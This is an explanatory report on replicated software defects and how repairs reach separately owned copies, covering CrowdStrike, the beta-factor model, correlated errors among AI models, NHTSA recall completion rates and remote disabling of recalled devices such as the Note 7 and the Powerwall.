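A copy that updates late can also miss a fix it needs, as with a switched-off laptop that missed the correction to Word, and the owner often cannot tell whether the next file will help or harm. While Samsung was investigating, What Hi-Fi?'s *A software update is killing Samsung soundbars* suggested that people whose soundbars still worked turn off automatic updates until the problem was resolved. The advice was sensible that week, but a soundbar left on that setting would also miss later corrections. CrowdStrike's remedies included releasing channel files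 in stages and giving customers more control over when they arrive.

### A repair channel for computers that cannot start

Microsoft has since built a way to repair computers that cannot start Windows, which it describes in *Quick machine recovery*. The feature became available to home users with the August 2025 security update, according to Windows Central's *What's Quick Machine Recovery and how to set it up*. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, it opens a small separate repair system that connects to the internet, searches Microsoft's update service for a fix, installs any it finds, and restarts the computer. If Windows still does not start, the repair system can try again.

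A faulty driver in the main system should not stop this separate system from running, but Microsoft calls the feature "best-effort". It works only over a cable or a Wi-Fi network with an ordinary password, and it can find a fix only after Microsoft has published one. The online search for fixes is on by default on home computers but off on those that organisations manage, the kind that crashed in 2024. Administrators of those computers have to turn it on before a crash.

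Disk encryption also remains an obstacle. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises companies on Microsoft's products, thinks the feature could speed up recovery after another mass crash, but expects that organisations will still have to manage BitLocker recovery keys and that someone will probably have to deal with individual computers.

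## How likely copies are to fail together, and how long the harm lasts

A company that ran CrowdStrike's sensor on both its main server and its backup could have lost both on 19 July 2024, while a backup without the sensor would have kept running. Engineers in the nuclear, railway and process industries mostly use the beta-factor model to estimate how much protection a spare gives.

### A backup with the same flaw

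The model, set out in ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, divides a component's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from common causes, which strike every identical component at once, and the remaining 1 − β strikes each component independently. If q is the probability that one component fails in a given period, the probability that two identical components both fail is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

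The first term is the common cause, and the second is the chance of two independent failures in the same period. For three components, the second term is cubed instead of squared. Suppose that q is 1%:

| β | Chance that one copy fails | Chance that both of two fail | Chance that all of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
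| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If each copy has a 1% chance of failing and the copies fail independently, adding a second copy makes total failure 100 times less likely. If a tenth of failures have a common cause that disables every copy, the second copy makes total failure only about nine times less likely, and a third adds almost no further protection.

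Under the safety standard IEC 61508, assessors estimate β from a checklist about a system's design and operation. For a design fault in software, β depends mostly on whether the copies encounter the trigger at the same time, since every copy has the fault from the start. A server and its backup usually process the same data, so their β is close to 1. β was much lower for the Word fault because people were saving different files.

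Identical copies make poor backups, but they can help when a job needs every copy to be right. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the job fails only when both are wrong, the failure rate rises from 4% when the errors are independent to 20% when they always coincide. If the job fails when either is wrong, the rate falls from 36% to 20%.

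Copies that check one another also all depend on whatever combines their answers. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three different AI models read the hazard statements for nine chemicals on official web pages, and a program took a majority vote. The best model made no errors in 90 runs and the vote made one, so voting protected against the weaker models but did not clearly beat the best. They calculated that the vote would lose most of its advantage over even the second-best model if the voting program failed on 5% of requests.

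### A million users and the hours they wait

The beta-factor model estimates whether copies fail in the same period, but not how long a fault stays in them. Exposure measures this by adding up the number of unrepaired copies over time:

E = ∫ U(t) dt

Here U(t) is the number of copies still unrepaired at time t, and the unit is the copy-hour. Ten laptops that each stay unrepaired for three hours add up to 30 copy-hours. For a shared service, each user who cannot use it counts as one copy.

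Take a service with a million users that stops for 4.28 hours, as S3 did in 2017. Its exposure is 4.28 million copy-hours.

If a million installed copies have a defect and their holders repair them at a steady pace until 62.1% are fixed after 15 months, the number of unrepaired copies falls from 1,000,000 to 379,000 and averages 689,500. The 62.1% figure is a completion rate from recalls, where each owner has to act. Over 15 months, or about 10,960 hours, the exposure is about 7.6 billion copy-hours, roughly 1,800 times that of the outage.

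The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that repairs happened at a steady pace. If all the repairs happened on the first day, the exposure would be 4.2 billion copy-hours, and if they all happened on the last day, it would be 11 billion. Even the lower figure is nearly 1,000 times the outage's exposure. After 15 months, the 379,000 remaining copies add another 3.3 billion copy-hours for every year that people keep using them unrepaired.

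### When the short outage does more harm

An hour of outage usually does much more harm to a copy than an hour with a dormant defect, so total harm is the exposure in copy-hours multiplied by h, the average harm per copy-hour. With the figures above, the two cases do equal harm when h for the defect is about 1/1,800 of h for the outage.

Suppose that each hour of the outage costs each user $1, for a total of $4.28 million, and that the defect costs a user $500 each time it occurs, perhaps by destroying a document. Which case is worse then depends on how often the defect occurs in an unrepaired copy.

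| How often the defect strikes each unrepaired copy | Total cost over 15 months | Compared with the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | $0.43 million | About a tenth |
| Once in 100 years | $4.3 million | About equal |
| Once in 10 years | $43 million | About ten times |

These totals assume that each failure does the same harm however many others happen at the same time. Often a failure does more harm when every copy fails together. If the defect makes each copy fail once in 100 years, for a day each time, only about 27 of the million copies are down at any one time. A hospital whose system had failed could then send patients to a neighbour, which it could not do if the neighbour's system had failed too. On the other hand, people can often make up for a short outage by doing the same work a few hours later.

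A replicated defect can also cause failures that are both nearly simultaneous and long-lasting. With CrowdStrike's defect, computers failed at almost the same time, and many were not repaired for days.

### How insurers price the two cases

Insurers also have to make this comparison, since one software fault can bring claims from thousands of customers. *Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017), written for the Lloyd's insurance market with the modelling firm Cyence, estimated the cost of two hypothetical attacks on businesses in the United States, Canada and Europe.

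In the first, activists hide malicious code in a hypervisor, the program that lets one physical server run many virtual machines. Cloud companies install the hypervisor without noticing the code. A year later, at a preset time, their servers crash, and they crash again whenever they restart. In the second, an analyst leaves a report on a train. The report describes an unknown flaw in an operating system with 45% of the market. Criminals buy the report and use the flaw to steal data.

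| | Cloud provider failure | Mass vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in a large event | $4.60 billion | $9.68 billion |
| 95% confidence interval | $1.60–10.85 billion | $4.12–15.63 billion |
| Losses in an extreme event | $53.05 billion | $28.72 billion |
| 95% confidence interval | $15.62–121.41 billion | $20.50–34.22 billion |
| Insured losses, large event | $0.62 billion | $0.76 billion |
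| Insured losses, extreme event | $8.14 billion | $2.07 billion |

The vulnerability costs about twice as much as the cloud failure in the large event, but the cloud failure costs nearly twice as much as the vulnerability in the extreme one. The confidence intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable. The cloud failure lasts 12 to 18 hours in the large event and two and a half to three days in the extreme one. Its cost grows more than elevenfold between the two events while its duration grows only about fourfold, though the extreme event may also affect more businesses.

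The two totals cover different kinds of harm. Most of the vulnerability's cost comes from data breaches, which lead to investigations, lawsuits and notices to customers, while the cloud figures cover lost income and extra expenses. Neither total includes damage to reputation.

The cloud failure in this scenario, like Google's outage of June 2025, is a replicated defect in servers that a few companies control. Even so, the least prepared customers in Maynard's account wait almost six days.

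In the vulnerability scenario, repair depends on each business. Attacks begin 20 weeks before anyone identifies the flaw. The first patch appears a week after that, but a fifth of attacks on machines that have it still succeed. A full patch takes another two weeks, and three months later more than 3% of companies remain exposed. Intruders who got in early may also have created other ways into a company's network, so losses can continue for years after the company installs the patch. An exposure figure that stops counting each machine once it is patched would miss these losses.

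*Cloud Down*, a follow-up study by Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, covered only cloud failure. Lloyd's estimated that losing a top cloud provider would cost the US economy $15 billion. The study covered 12.4 million American businesses and, according to Lloyd's, used records of which businesses depended on which providers instead of estimating this from market shares. The figure doesn't directly revise the 2017 estimates because the study covers a different area and uses a different method. It also has no new estimate for a mass vulnerability to compare with the cloud figure.

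### Shared errors in AI models

Security specialists call widespread dependence on one program a software monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Algorithmic monoculture applies the idea to decisions, as when every bank uses the same algorithm to judge loan applications. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the theory in 2021. They showed that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare, because everyone makes the same mistakes. A group of less consistent but independent judges can do better.

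Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They doubt, for example, that it makes people more likely to be shut out of every opportunity, and they caution against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes. They used data from two leaderboards. The one run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on many right answers.

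On HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had more options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

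Random choice is a low standard, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two strangers might choose the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related argument that the amount of excess agreement depends on what researchers count as independence and on which models and questions they include.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been independent. But all the firms were filling the same job, so even perfectly accurate rankings would have favoured the same people. The simulation therefore does not settle the dispute with Hedden and Raghavan.

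Two copies of one model have more in common than two different models. In the preprint *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, independent researchers Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two copies failed together on 6,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. Both agents ran the same model from the French company Mistral. The first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%. In the beta-factor model, these figures correspond to a β of about 0.95.

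Some of this has causes other than flaws particular to that model. Some tasks are too hard for most models, and an agent that receives bad work may fail because of it. When one of the agents ran a model from another company, both still failed on 79% of the tasks where at least one did. In a separate test where neither agent passed work to the other, two agents running the Mistral model both failed on 83 to 85% of such tasks, so bad work passed along cannot be the whole explanation. Using a different model for one agent consistently weakened the association between failures, but choosing that model from a different company had no reliable further effect.

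Using a better model doesn't necessarily stop copies from failing together. Beaumaster and Schrater had three copies of a model observe the same teammate in cooperative tasks and infer something hidden, such as which rule the teammate was following. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. When one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five, compared with about half the time for GPT-5.4-mini.

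### Different prompts, tools and training

One objection is that people rarely use two copies of a model the same way. A law firm may give its copy detailed instructions and a database of cases, while a game studio trains another to play a pirate character. Even a single copy can give different answers to the same question, because models usually generate text partly at random.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) relies on this randomness in a system that takes a vote among several runs of a model. It assumes that runs with different random seeds make independent errors. The results from Bhardwaj and colleagues make this doubtful, at least for difficult tasks. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work by Wu and others, who found that the code a model writes is less varied than the code it learned from. Changing the prompts or the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, did not solve this.

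Tools can make a larger difference. A copy that looks up a drug dose may avoid a mistake that another copy repeats from memory. But copies that share a tool can also fail together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that a shared search index or shared monitoring data can cause this if it is corrupted, and using different models would not prevent it.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that researchers should compare whole configurations, including instructions, memory and tools. Their own experiment was a first step that covered 38 models without tools. They estimated how differently two models write by measuring how well a compression program could shrink their texts together, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten sets of questions. On a scale of shared error where 0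 means no more agreement than chance, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and the pairs that differed most scored 0.086, which is about half as much but still above chance.

Fine-tuning, or further training, changes some derivative models more than others. Kim and colleagues found that when a Llama model that can interpret images and the text-only model it came from both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Among the Hugging Face models, though, a shared base architecture raised agreement by only 7.6 percentage points on average, which suggests that many related models differ more than those two.

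Even separate development does not guarantee independent failures. In an experiment recounted in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program can fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 leading AI models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to how often pairs of them failed together predicted 2.6%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and some may have had a wrong answer in the key.

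These studies mostly measure ordinary mistakes, which depend on the questions people happen to ask. An attacker can choose the question and try it on every copy. Differences in use protect only the copies whose prompts, tools or training happen to block the attack.

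## Recalls, where repair depends on each owner

The comparison of copy-hours above used a repair rate of 62.1%, the share of a million defective copies that owners were assumed to have repaired after 15 months. That figure comes from US vehicle recalls, which produce unusually detailed records of how a fix reaches separately owned copies. Manufacturers have to report how many vehicles they recalled and, every three months, how many they have repaired. In most recalls the owner has to take the car to a dealer, but manufacturers can now correct some faults through the car's network connection.

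### A letter, a free repair and a count

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. A recall starts when NHTSA or a manufacturer determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a federal safety standard. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the manufacturer must then file a defect report that identifies the vehicles, summarises the danger and explains how it will repair them free of charge. Within 60 days it must notify the owners by first-class mail. If no repair is ready, it sends an interim letter and then a second letter when the repair is available. It reports its progress to NHTSA for eight consecutive quarters and then once a year for three years.

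Repairs for the largest recalls are often late. NHTSA (2026) found that manufacturers had a final repair available within two months for 79% of the vehicle recalls of 2021 to 2025, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles. In 41 recalls, covering about 6 million vehicles, the repair took more than a year. For some dangerous faults, owners are advised that, until the car is repaired, they should not drive it or should park it outside and away from buildings. This is a form of containment, but it works only if the owner reads and follows the advice.

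The manufacturer also has to know who the owners are. On average, manufacturers completed 67.0% of the repairs in vehicle recalls from 2023, but less than 28% in recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment. NHTSA thinks the main reason is that most people register their vehicles with a state, so a manufacturer can get an accurate name and address, whereas few people register a child seat.

### How NHTSA calculates the completion rate

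NHTSA uses the same formula for every recall:

completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Vehicles counted as repaired include those the manufacturer inspected and found not to need the repair, and those returned to its inventory. If a company recalls 100,000 cars and repairs 60,000, and 8,000 others have been scrapped or exported, the completion rate is 60,000 out of 92,000, or 65.2%.

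Subtracting scrapped cars from the recall total makes sense because they can no longer hurt anyone, but it makes less sense to subtract cars whose owners the manufacturer could not find. Manufacturers report undeliverable recall letters alongside scrapped and exported vehicles. If they deduct the cars with undeliverable letters as "unavailable", the completion rate rises even though those cars may still be on the road with the defect.

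When NHTSA averages repair rates across several recalls, it weights them by the number of vehicles. Its report gives the example of two Fiat Chrysler recalls from 2020. The company repaired all of the roughly 700 vehicles in one and 86% of the roughly 3,000 in the other. A simple average would be 93%, but the weighted rate is 89% because most of the vehicles were in the second recall. Weighting matters a great deal across the industry because more than a quarter of the recalls NHTSA studied had fewer than 600 vehicles, while the largest had over 5 million.

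### Which cars owners bring in

NHTSA's study, published in January 2025, covered recalls of cars, light trucks, minivans and sport utility vehicles. To compare recalls at the same stage, NHTSA used each manufacturer's fifth quarterly report, or an earlier one if the manufacturer had already repaired every vehicle. For recalls issued from 2018 to 2022, the major manufacturers had repaired 62.1% of the vehicles by that report. Subaru averaged above 80%, and BMW averaged 49.0%.

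These five quarters start when the repair becomes available. If a manufacturer needs a year to design a part and produce enough of it, the completion rate does not include that year, even though people are driving the defective cars. The 15 months used earlier to calculate exposure are therefore shorter than the time many owners spend with a defect.

NHTSA tested 13 possible predictors of the completion rate and found three that mattered most: the manufacturer, the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, and the delay before a repair was available. Completion rates differed greatly by age.

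| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Vehicles repaired by the fifth quarterly report |
|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

The last two figures are swapped in NHTSA's summary table, almost certainly because of a labelling error. For recalls issued in 2018, for example, the table gives 40.4% for vehicles aged four to nine, but in the appendix every model year in that range has a rate of at least 55.8%. The report's text also says that rates fall as vehicles age.

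One likely reason is that new cars go back to the manufacturer's dealers for servicing and warranty work, and the dealers know who bought them. An older car may have had three owners and be serviced by a local mechanic with no connection to the manufacturer. But of the 2,515 recalls in the study that involved only vehicles up to four years old, 552 still had completion rates below 75%.

Delay also seems to lower the repair rate. When manufacturers told owners within 60 days that a repair was available, the manufacturers went on to repair roughly 80% of the vehicles, compared with roughly 50% when they took a year. NHTSA suggests that some owners become frustrated or lose interest after asking for a repair and learning that the dealer has no parts.

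These factors are hard to separate because they often occur together. The recalls of air bags made by the Japanese supplier Takata, for example, involved both vehicles up to 20 years old and a severe shortage of parts. Mercedes-Benz repaired 12.2% of the vehicles in its Takata recalls, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. A company with many old cars and Takata air bags would look worse than one without them even if both tried equally hard to reach their customers. NHTSA says it cannot conclude from these figures that any manufacturer truly did better than another.

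### What the counts leave out

Recall completion rates depend on the manufacturers' own reports. NHTSA cannot verify how many vehicles a manufacturer has repaired, or how many it has correctly deducted as scrapped, stolen or exported. NHTSA does not say that companies inflate the rates, but nobody outside a company has the data to check.

Manufacturers also do not have to break the totals down by model or model year. A recall of 100,000 cars from 2014 and 2015 might include 99,000 from 2014 or only 1,000. About 55% of the recalls in the study covered more than one model year, and NHTSA classified each of these by its oldest model year. The table above may understate how much an individual car's age matters, since a recall in the bottom row can include many newer cars.

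NHTSA also has no data on owners' incomes or where they live, and no direct measure of how serious each defect is. The three main factors, which are manufacturer, age and delay, help predict completion rates, but NHTSA's final statistical model, which uses them, came within ten percentage points of the actual rate for only 61% of recalls.

### After eight quarterly reports

NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 covers recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report that year, after owners had about two years to respond. Completion rates still varied widely among large recalls.

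| Manufacturer and recall number | Vehicles recalled | Repaired by the eighth quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 22V702 | 1,096,762 | 99.3% |
| Honda, 23V431 | 1,209,673 | 84.0% |
| Ford, 23V162 | 1,280,726 | 39.2% |
| Nissan, 23V067 | 404,690 | 16.1% |

NHTSA warns against using the list to compare manufacturers or recalls, because parts for some repairs are scarce or delayed. The rates can also keep rising, since recalls do not expire. The rates still show that, after two years, almost every vehicle in one recall may be repaired while most in another are not.

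Tesla had 12 recalls on the list. It had repaired between 96.5% and 99.7% of the vehicles in each of the five largest, which ranged from 29,348 vehicles to more than a million, and between 69.4% and 88.7% in each of the seven smaller ones. The list does not give the method of repair, but NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130* (2026) shows that one of the smaller recalls, with a rate of 74.3%, was for second-row seat frames that might not be properly secured. Someone has to work on the car to secure a seat, whereas the highest rates probably come from faults that Tesla could correct by sending new software.

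### Repairs sent over the air

Several manufacturers now use over-the-air updates for recalls, sending a software change to the vehicle through a network so that it doesn't need to go to a workshop. The table shows how many vehicles were in recalls that used these updates for at least part of the repair, and their approximate share of all recalled vehicles, calculated from NHTSA's totals.

| Year of recall | Vehicles | Share of all recalled vehicles | Teslas among them |
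|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,964,505 | 7% | 11,728 |
| 2022 | 5,226,126 | 17% | 3,738,144 |
| 2023 | 2,681,425 | 8% | 2,569,151 |
| 2024 | 6,789,628 | 23% | 5,098,363 |
| 2025 | 4,404,887 | 15% | 679,242 |

The yearly totals show no steady trend, because a single recall can add a couple of million cars. Tesla accounted for nearly all the vehicles in 2023 but less than a sixth in 2025, when Ford accounted for more than half. The totals probably overstate how many vehicles avoided a workshop visit, since they include recalls in which an update was only part of the repair, and a car in two recalls presumably counts twice.

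An over-the-air update can repair a defect before the recall is announced. In September 2026 the electric-car maker Rivian recalled 98,828 vehicles because of a fault in their rearview camera software. Castillo (2026) reported in *Rivian Recalls 98,828 R1 and R2 Over Rearview Camera Bug* that Rivian had already included the fix in two earlier software updates. Owners whose cars had installed either update had nothing left to do when the recall was announced.

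### An update that caused a recall

The channel that delivers a repair can also deliver a defect, as CrowdStrike's customers found in 2024. Tesla had a much milder case in April 2026. Its version 2026.8.6 software could leave the rearview camera's image blank for up to 11 seconds after the car powered up, longer than US safety standards allow. A driver who reversed during that time had to use the mirrors and look over a shoulder.

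Tesla's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026). On 10 April Tesla's engineers learned that one of the company's test cars had shown the delay, and Tesla stopped releasing the update to more customers. The next day it began sending a corrected version, 2026.8.6.1. It spent the following two weeks working out which cars the fault could affect, decided on 27 April that it had to recall them, and filed its report on 4 May. The recall covered 218,868 cars, all with a type of onboard computer that Tesla had stopped installing by January 2024.

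By the day of the filing, more than 99.92% of these cars had the corrected software, which left at most about 175 without it. Tesla knew of 27 warranty claims and two other reports that might be related, but of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla repaired the cars with one more update, which moved them to a newer version rather than rolling them back. This was possible because the cars could still download software, unlike Samsung's soundbars in 2025.

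A completion rate of 99.92% in just over three weeks is very high for a recall, but these cars were unusually easy to repair. They were recalled only because they had run software that Tesla released in 2026, more than two years after it built the last of them. Nearly all of them must therefore have been able to receive updates shortly before the recall. A car that had sat in a garage without a connection for two years would not have received the faulty version, so it would not have been counted.

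The figure also comes from Tesla itself, but it is probably based on better information than a dealer's paperwork, because a connected car can report which software version it is running.

The rest of the recall went ahead as usual. In *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* (2026), its letter to Tesla, NHTSA expected the company to mail owners by 3 July, 12 weeks after it had started sending the fix. Tesla also had to submit the same eight quarterly reports and three annual reports as for any other recall. Tesla's letter told owners about a repair that most of their cars already had. Sending 218,868 letters can still be useful when at most 175 cars need attention, because the owner of a car that has lost its connection may have no other way to find out.

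An earlier Tesla recall with the same title, "Rearview Camera Image May Not Display", went much more slowly. Tesla began notifying owners in April 2022 and about four years later had repaired 305,941 of 356,309 cars, or 85.9%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V00D* (2026). This slow progress suggests that owners had to bring their cars in. A driver would notice much the same fault in either recall, but the repair time depends on whether the cause is in the software or the hardware.

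### Whether an installed update removes the danger

NHTSA counts a car as repaired once the manufacturer has applied its remedy. For the delayed camera image, this is close to what an owner cares about, because anyone can shift into reverse and see whether the picture appears. For a defect that involves how drivers behave, it is much less clear that applying the remedy fixes the problem.

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, covering every model it had equipped with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume*. The remedy was a software update with several parts, meant to limit misuse and make drivers pay more attention.

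Tesla installed the remedy quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 89.7% of the 2,031,220 vehicles (1,821,966) had it by the first quarterly report and 98.8% by the eighth.

NHTSA closed its original investigation of Autopilot because of the recall and at the same time opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. According to its *EA22002 Close Resume*, the agency had found the system's controls and warnings insufficient in certain circumstances.

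One concern was that drivers had to turn on parts of the remedy themselves. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported that NHTSA said the remedy required the owner to opt in and let a driver readily reverse it. Tesla added a setting that let drivers turn on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, but IoT World Today reported that this was not the default on cars that had received the remedy after sale. Another new function slowed the car more noticeably when Autopilot switched off, to alert the driver to take over. Fortune (2024) reported that drivers had to activate this function themselves, and that investigators had asked Tesla how many had done so. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune that he "struggled to believe" much analysis had shown that the changes would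 improve safety.

In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA also listed 20 crashes of vehicles that already had the remedy. In five of them, the driver appeared to have overridden the steering by accident, which turned off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. A driver might not realise that the car has stopped steering itself. But these crashes, among roughly 2 million vehicles, do not show that the remedy failed, because it might have prevented many others. A fair comparison would need the distance people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage data since the update.

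The agency's own test is more direct evidence. Its engineers covered the camera in cars with and without the remedy and found no difference in when the driver warnings began. The test was preliminary and limited to blocked cameras, so the remedy may still have improved the warnings in ordinary driving.

The inquiry also covered changes Tesla made after the recall. Tesla had altered how sensitively the system checked drivers' attention after they turned Autopilot on, and NHTSA wanted to know why and to what effect. A replaced bolt normally stays in place, but a manufacturer can remotely change software that already counts as a completed repair, and the completion rate will stay the same. The change may be an improvement, but confirming that requires another test.

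A dealer-fitted part can also be inadequate. For either kind of repair, the completion rate measures how many vehicles received the manufacturer's remedy, and a separate investigation is needed to establish whether the remedy works.

### What a remote repair depends on

Tesla can update most of its cars remotely, but the Autopilot figures show that the last few are still hard to repair. Its count of repaired vehicles rose by 95,627 between the first and second quarterly reports, but by only 1,858 between the seventh and eighth, leaving 23,728 without the remedy. A car has to be connected to receive an update, and some of these may have been out of network coverage or in storage. Others may have had owners who did not install updates.

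Other vehicles had probably been scrapped. In two years of reports on more than 2 million vehicles, Tesla deducted none as scrapped, stolen or exported, and it is hard to believe that none were. Deducting them would have raised its completion rate. The defect also remains in any disconnected car that someone is still driving, and a letter or a workshop visit may be the only way left to get that car repaired.

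The program that installs updates also has to work. Tesla's camera fault did not affect that program, so the company could correct 218,868 cars remotely. If the update had cut the cars off from later updates, as LockState's did with its door locks in 2017, they would all have needed a technician at once, and the recall would have become an ordinary one with a very long wait for repairs. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to test above all that a car can still accept the next update after installing the current one.

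Finally, software has to be able to correct the fault. It cannot replace a defective part such as a Takata air bag, though it can sometimes limit how people use the product until someone replaces the part. In April 2023, Tesla began notifying owners of a recall of 3,470 cars for their seat frames. By the end of 2025 it had repaired 2,743 of the cars, or 79%, although it could presumably have sent new software to nearly all of them within weeks.

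## Switching off or limiting devices already sold

New software can sometimes make a faulty battery less likely to catch fire, though it cannot replace the battery. In remote disablement, a maker uses a command or an update to switch off or limit a product its customer already owns. Forced degradation is the milder form, in which the product still works but does less than before.

Switching off or limiting a device contains a defect without repairing it. An update that does this to a phone with a dangerous battery makes the phone less dangerous but less useful. The battery is still there, so the owner still needs a replacement or a refund.

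### Samsung's updates to the Galaxy Note 7

Samsung sold about 3 million Galaxy Note 7 phones in 2016 and recalled them because their batteries could overheat and catch fire. The replacement phones posed the same danger, so Samsung stopped making the model and offered US owners a refund or an exchange.

In November 2016, Samsung announced an update for Note 7 phones in the US that would stop them from charging beyond 60%. It would also show a reminder every time the owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen. On 9 December, Samsung announced another update, due from 19 December, that would stop the phones from charging at all. According to Android Central's *Verizon rolls out Note 7 update that stops phone from charging*, a phone with this update and an empty battery could run only while plugged in.

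US mobile carriers had to send the update to their customers' phones, and Verizon, the largest, at first refused, citing concern for people who had no other device to switch to (Fortune, 2016). A week later, it agreed to send the update, but not until 5 January, so that customers could still reach their families and the emergency services during the holidays. It still urged them to stop using the phone immediately (Verizon, 2016). T-Mobile scheduled the update for 27 December, AT&T for 5 January and Sprint for 8 January (MacRumors, 2016).

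Elliot Kaye, who chaired the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), gave the last figure below in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (2017).

| Date | Stage of the recall | US phones returned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Samsung announces the 60% limit | Nearly 85% |
| 9 December 2016 | Samsung announces the end of charging | More than 93% |
| 24 January 2017 | The carriers' release dates have passed | 97% |

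The share of phones still with their owners fell by more than half twice, from about 15% to under 7% and then to 3%. The updates may well have persuaded people to return their phones, but Samsung was also sending notices and offering an extra $100 to customers who bought another of its devices, and some owners would have returned theirs eventually anyway.

Worldwide returns also rose, from about 90% (PhoneArena, *Galaxy Note 7 return rate hits 90%*) to more than 96% (Samsung, *Our safety promise*, 2017). Samsung also took strong measures in other countries, so this rise does not help isolate the effect of the American updates.

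The ordinary recall probably deserves most of the credit, since nearly 85% of US owners had responded before the first update limited their phones, already far above the 62.1% that car makers averaged after 15 months. The updates mattered more for phones that were never returned. An unreturned phone that can no longer charge still lowers the return rate, but it is less dangerous than one charged every night.

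### Home batteries that Tesla emptied remotely

Tesla's Powerwall 2 is a battery that stores electricity for a home, often from solar panels, and supplies power during a blackout. On 13 November 2025, Tesla recalled about 10,500 of them in the United States because cells from an outside supplier could overheat. According to CPSC's *Tesla Recalls Powerwall 2 AC Battery Power Systems* (2025), Tesla had received 22 reports of overheating, including six of smoke and five of fire. The fires had caused minor property damage and no injuries.

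The remedy was a free replacement, which requires an installer to visit each house. Without waiting for those visits, Tesla sent a command that discharged the affected batteries and left them empty.

The benefit can be large even though the command repairs nothing. If installers replace the 10,500 batteries at a steady pace over a year, the exposure, which counts every unrepaired battery, is 46 million battery-hours with or without the command. But if Tesla empties 98% of the batteries after one day and installers replace the other 210 steadily over the year, the time that batteries spend charged and defective falls from 46 million battery-hours to about 1.2 million.

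### Google's limits on older Pixel phones

On 8 January 2025, Google began sending an automatic update to the Pixel 4a, a phone from 2020. In *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* (2025), Google said the update would improve the "stability" of the battery's performance and would reduce battery capacity on some phones.

Android Authority's *Pixel 4a is being recalled* (2025) reported that Google had lowered the maximum voltage of one supplier's batteries from 4.45 to 3.95 volts. A lithium-ion battery's voltage rises as it charges, so a lower maximum makes charging stop early. The 11% cut in maximum voltage reduced the phones' charging capacity by about 56%.

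Google did not mention overheating in its announcement. Owners learned of it in March from a recall notice by the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, which warned of fire and burns.

Google was more open about the Pixel 6a, explaining in *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) that a mandatory update would reduce the risk of overheating. Every Pixel 6a received the update from 8 July 2025, but it limits only certain phones, once their batteries reach 400 charge cycles. Affected owners get a reminder at 375 cycles, and the limits end when they replace the battery. The ACCC reported that overheating had already caused serious burns.

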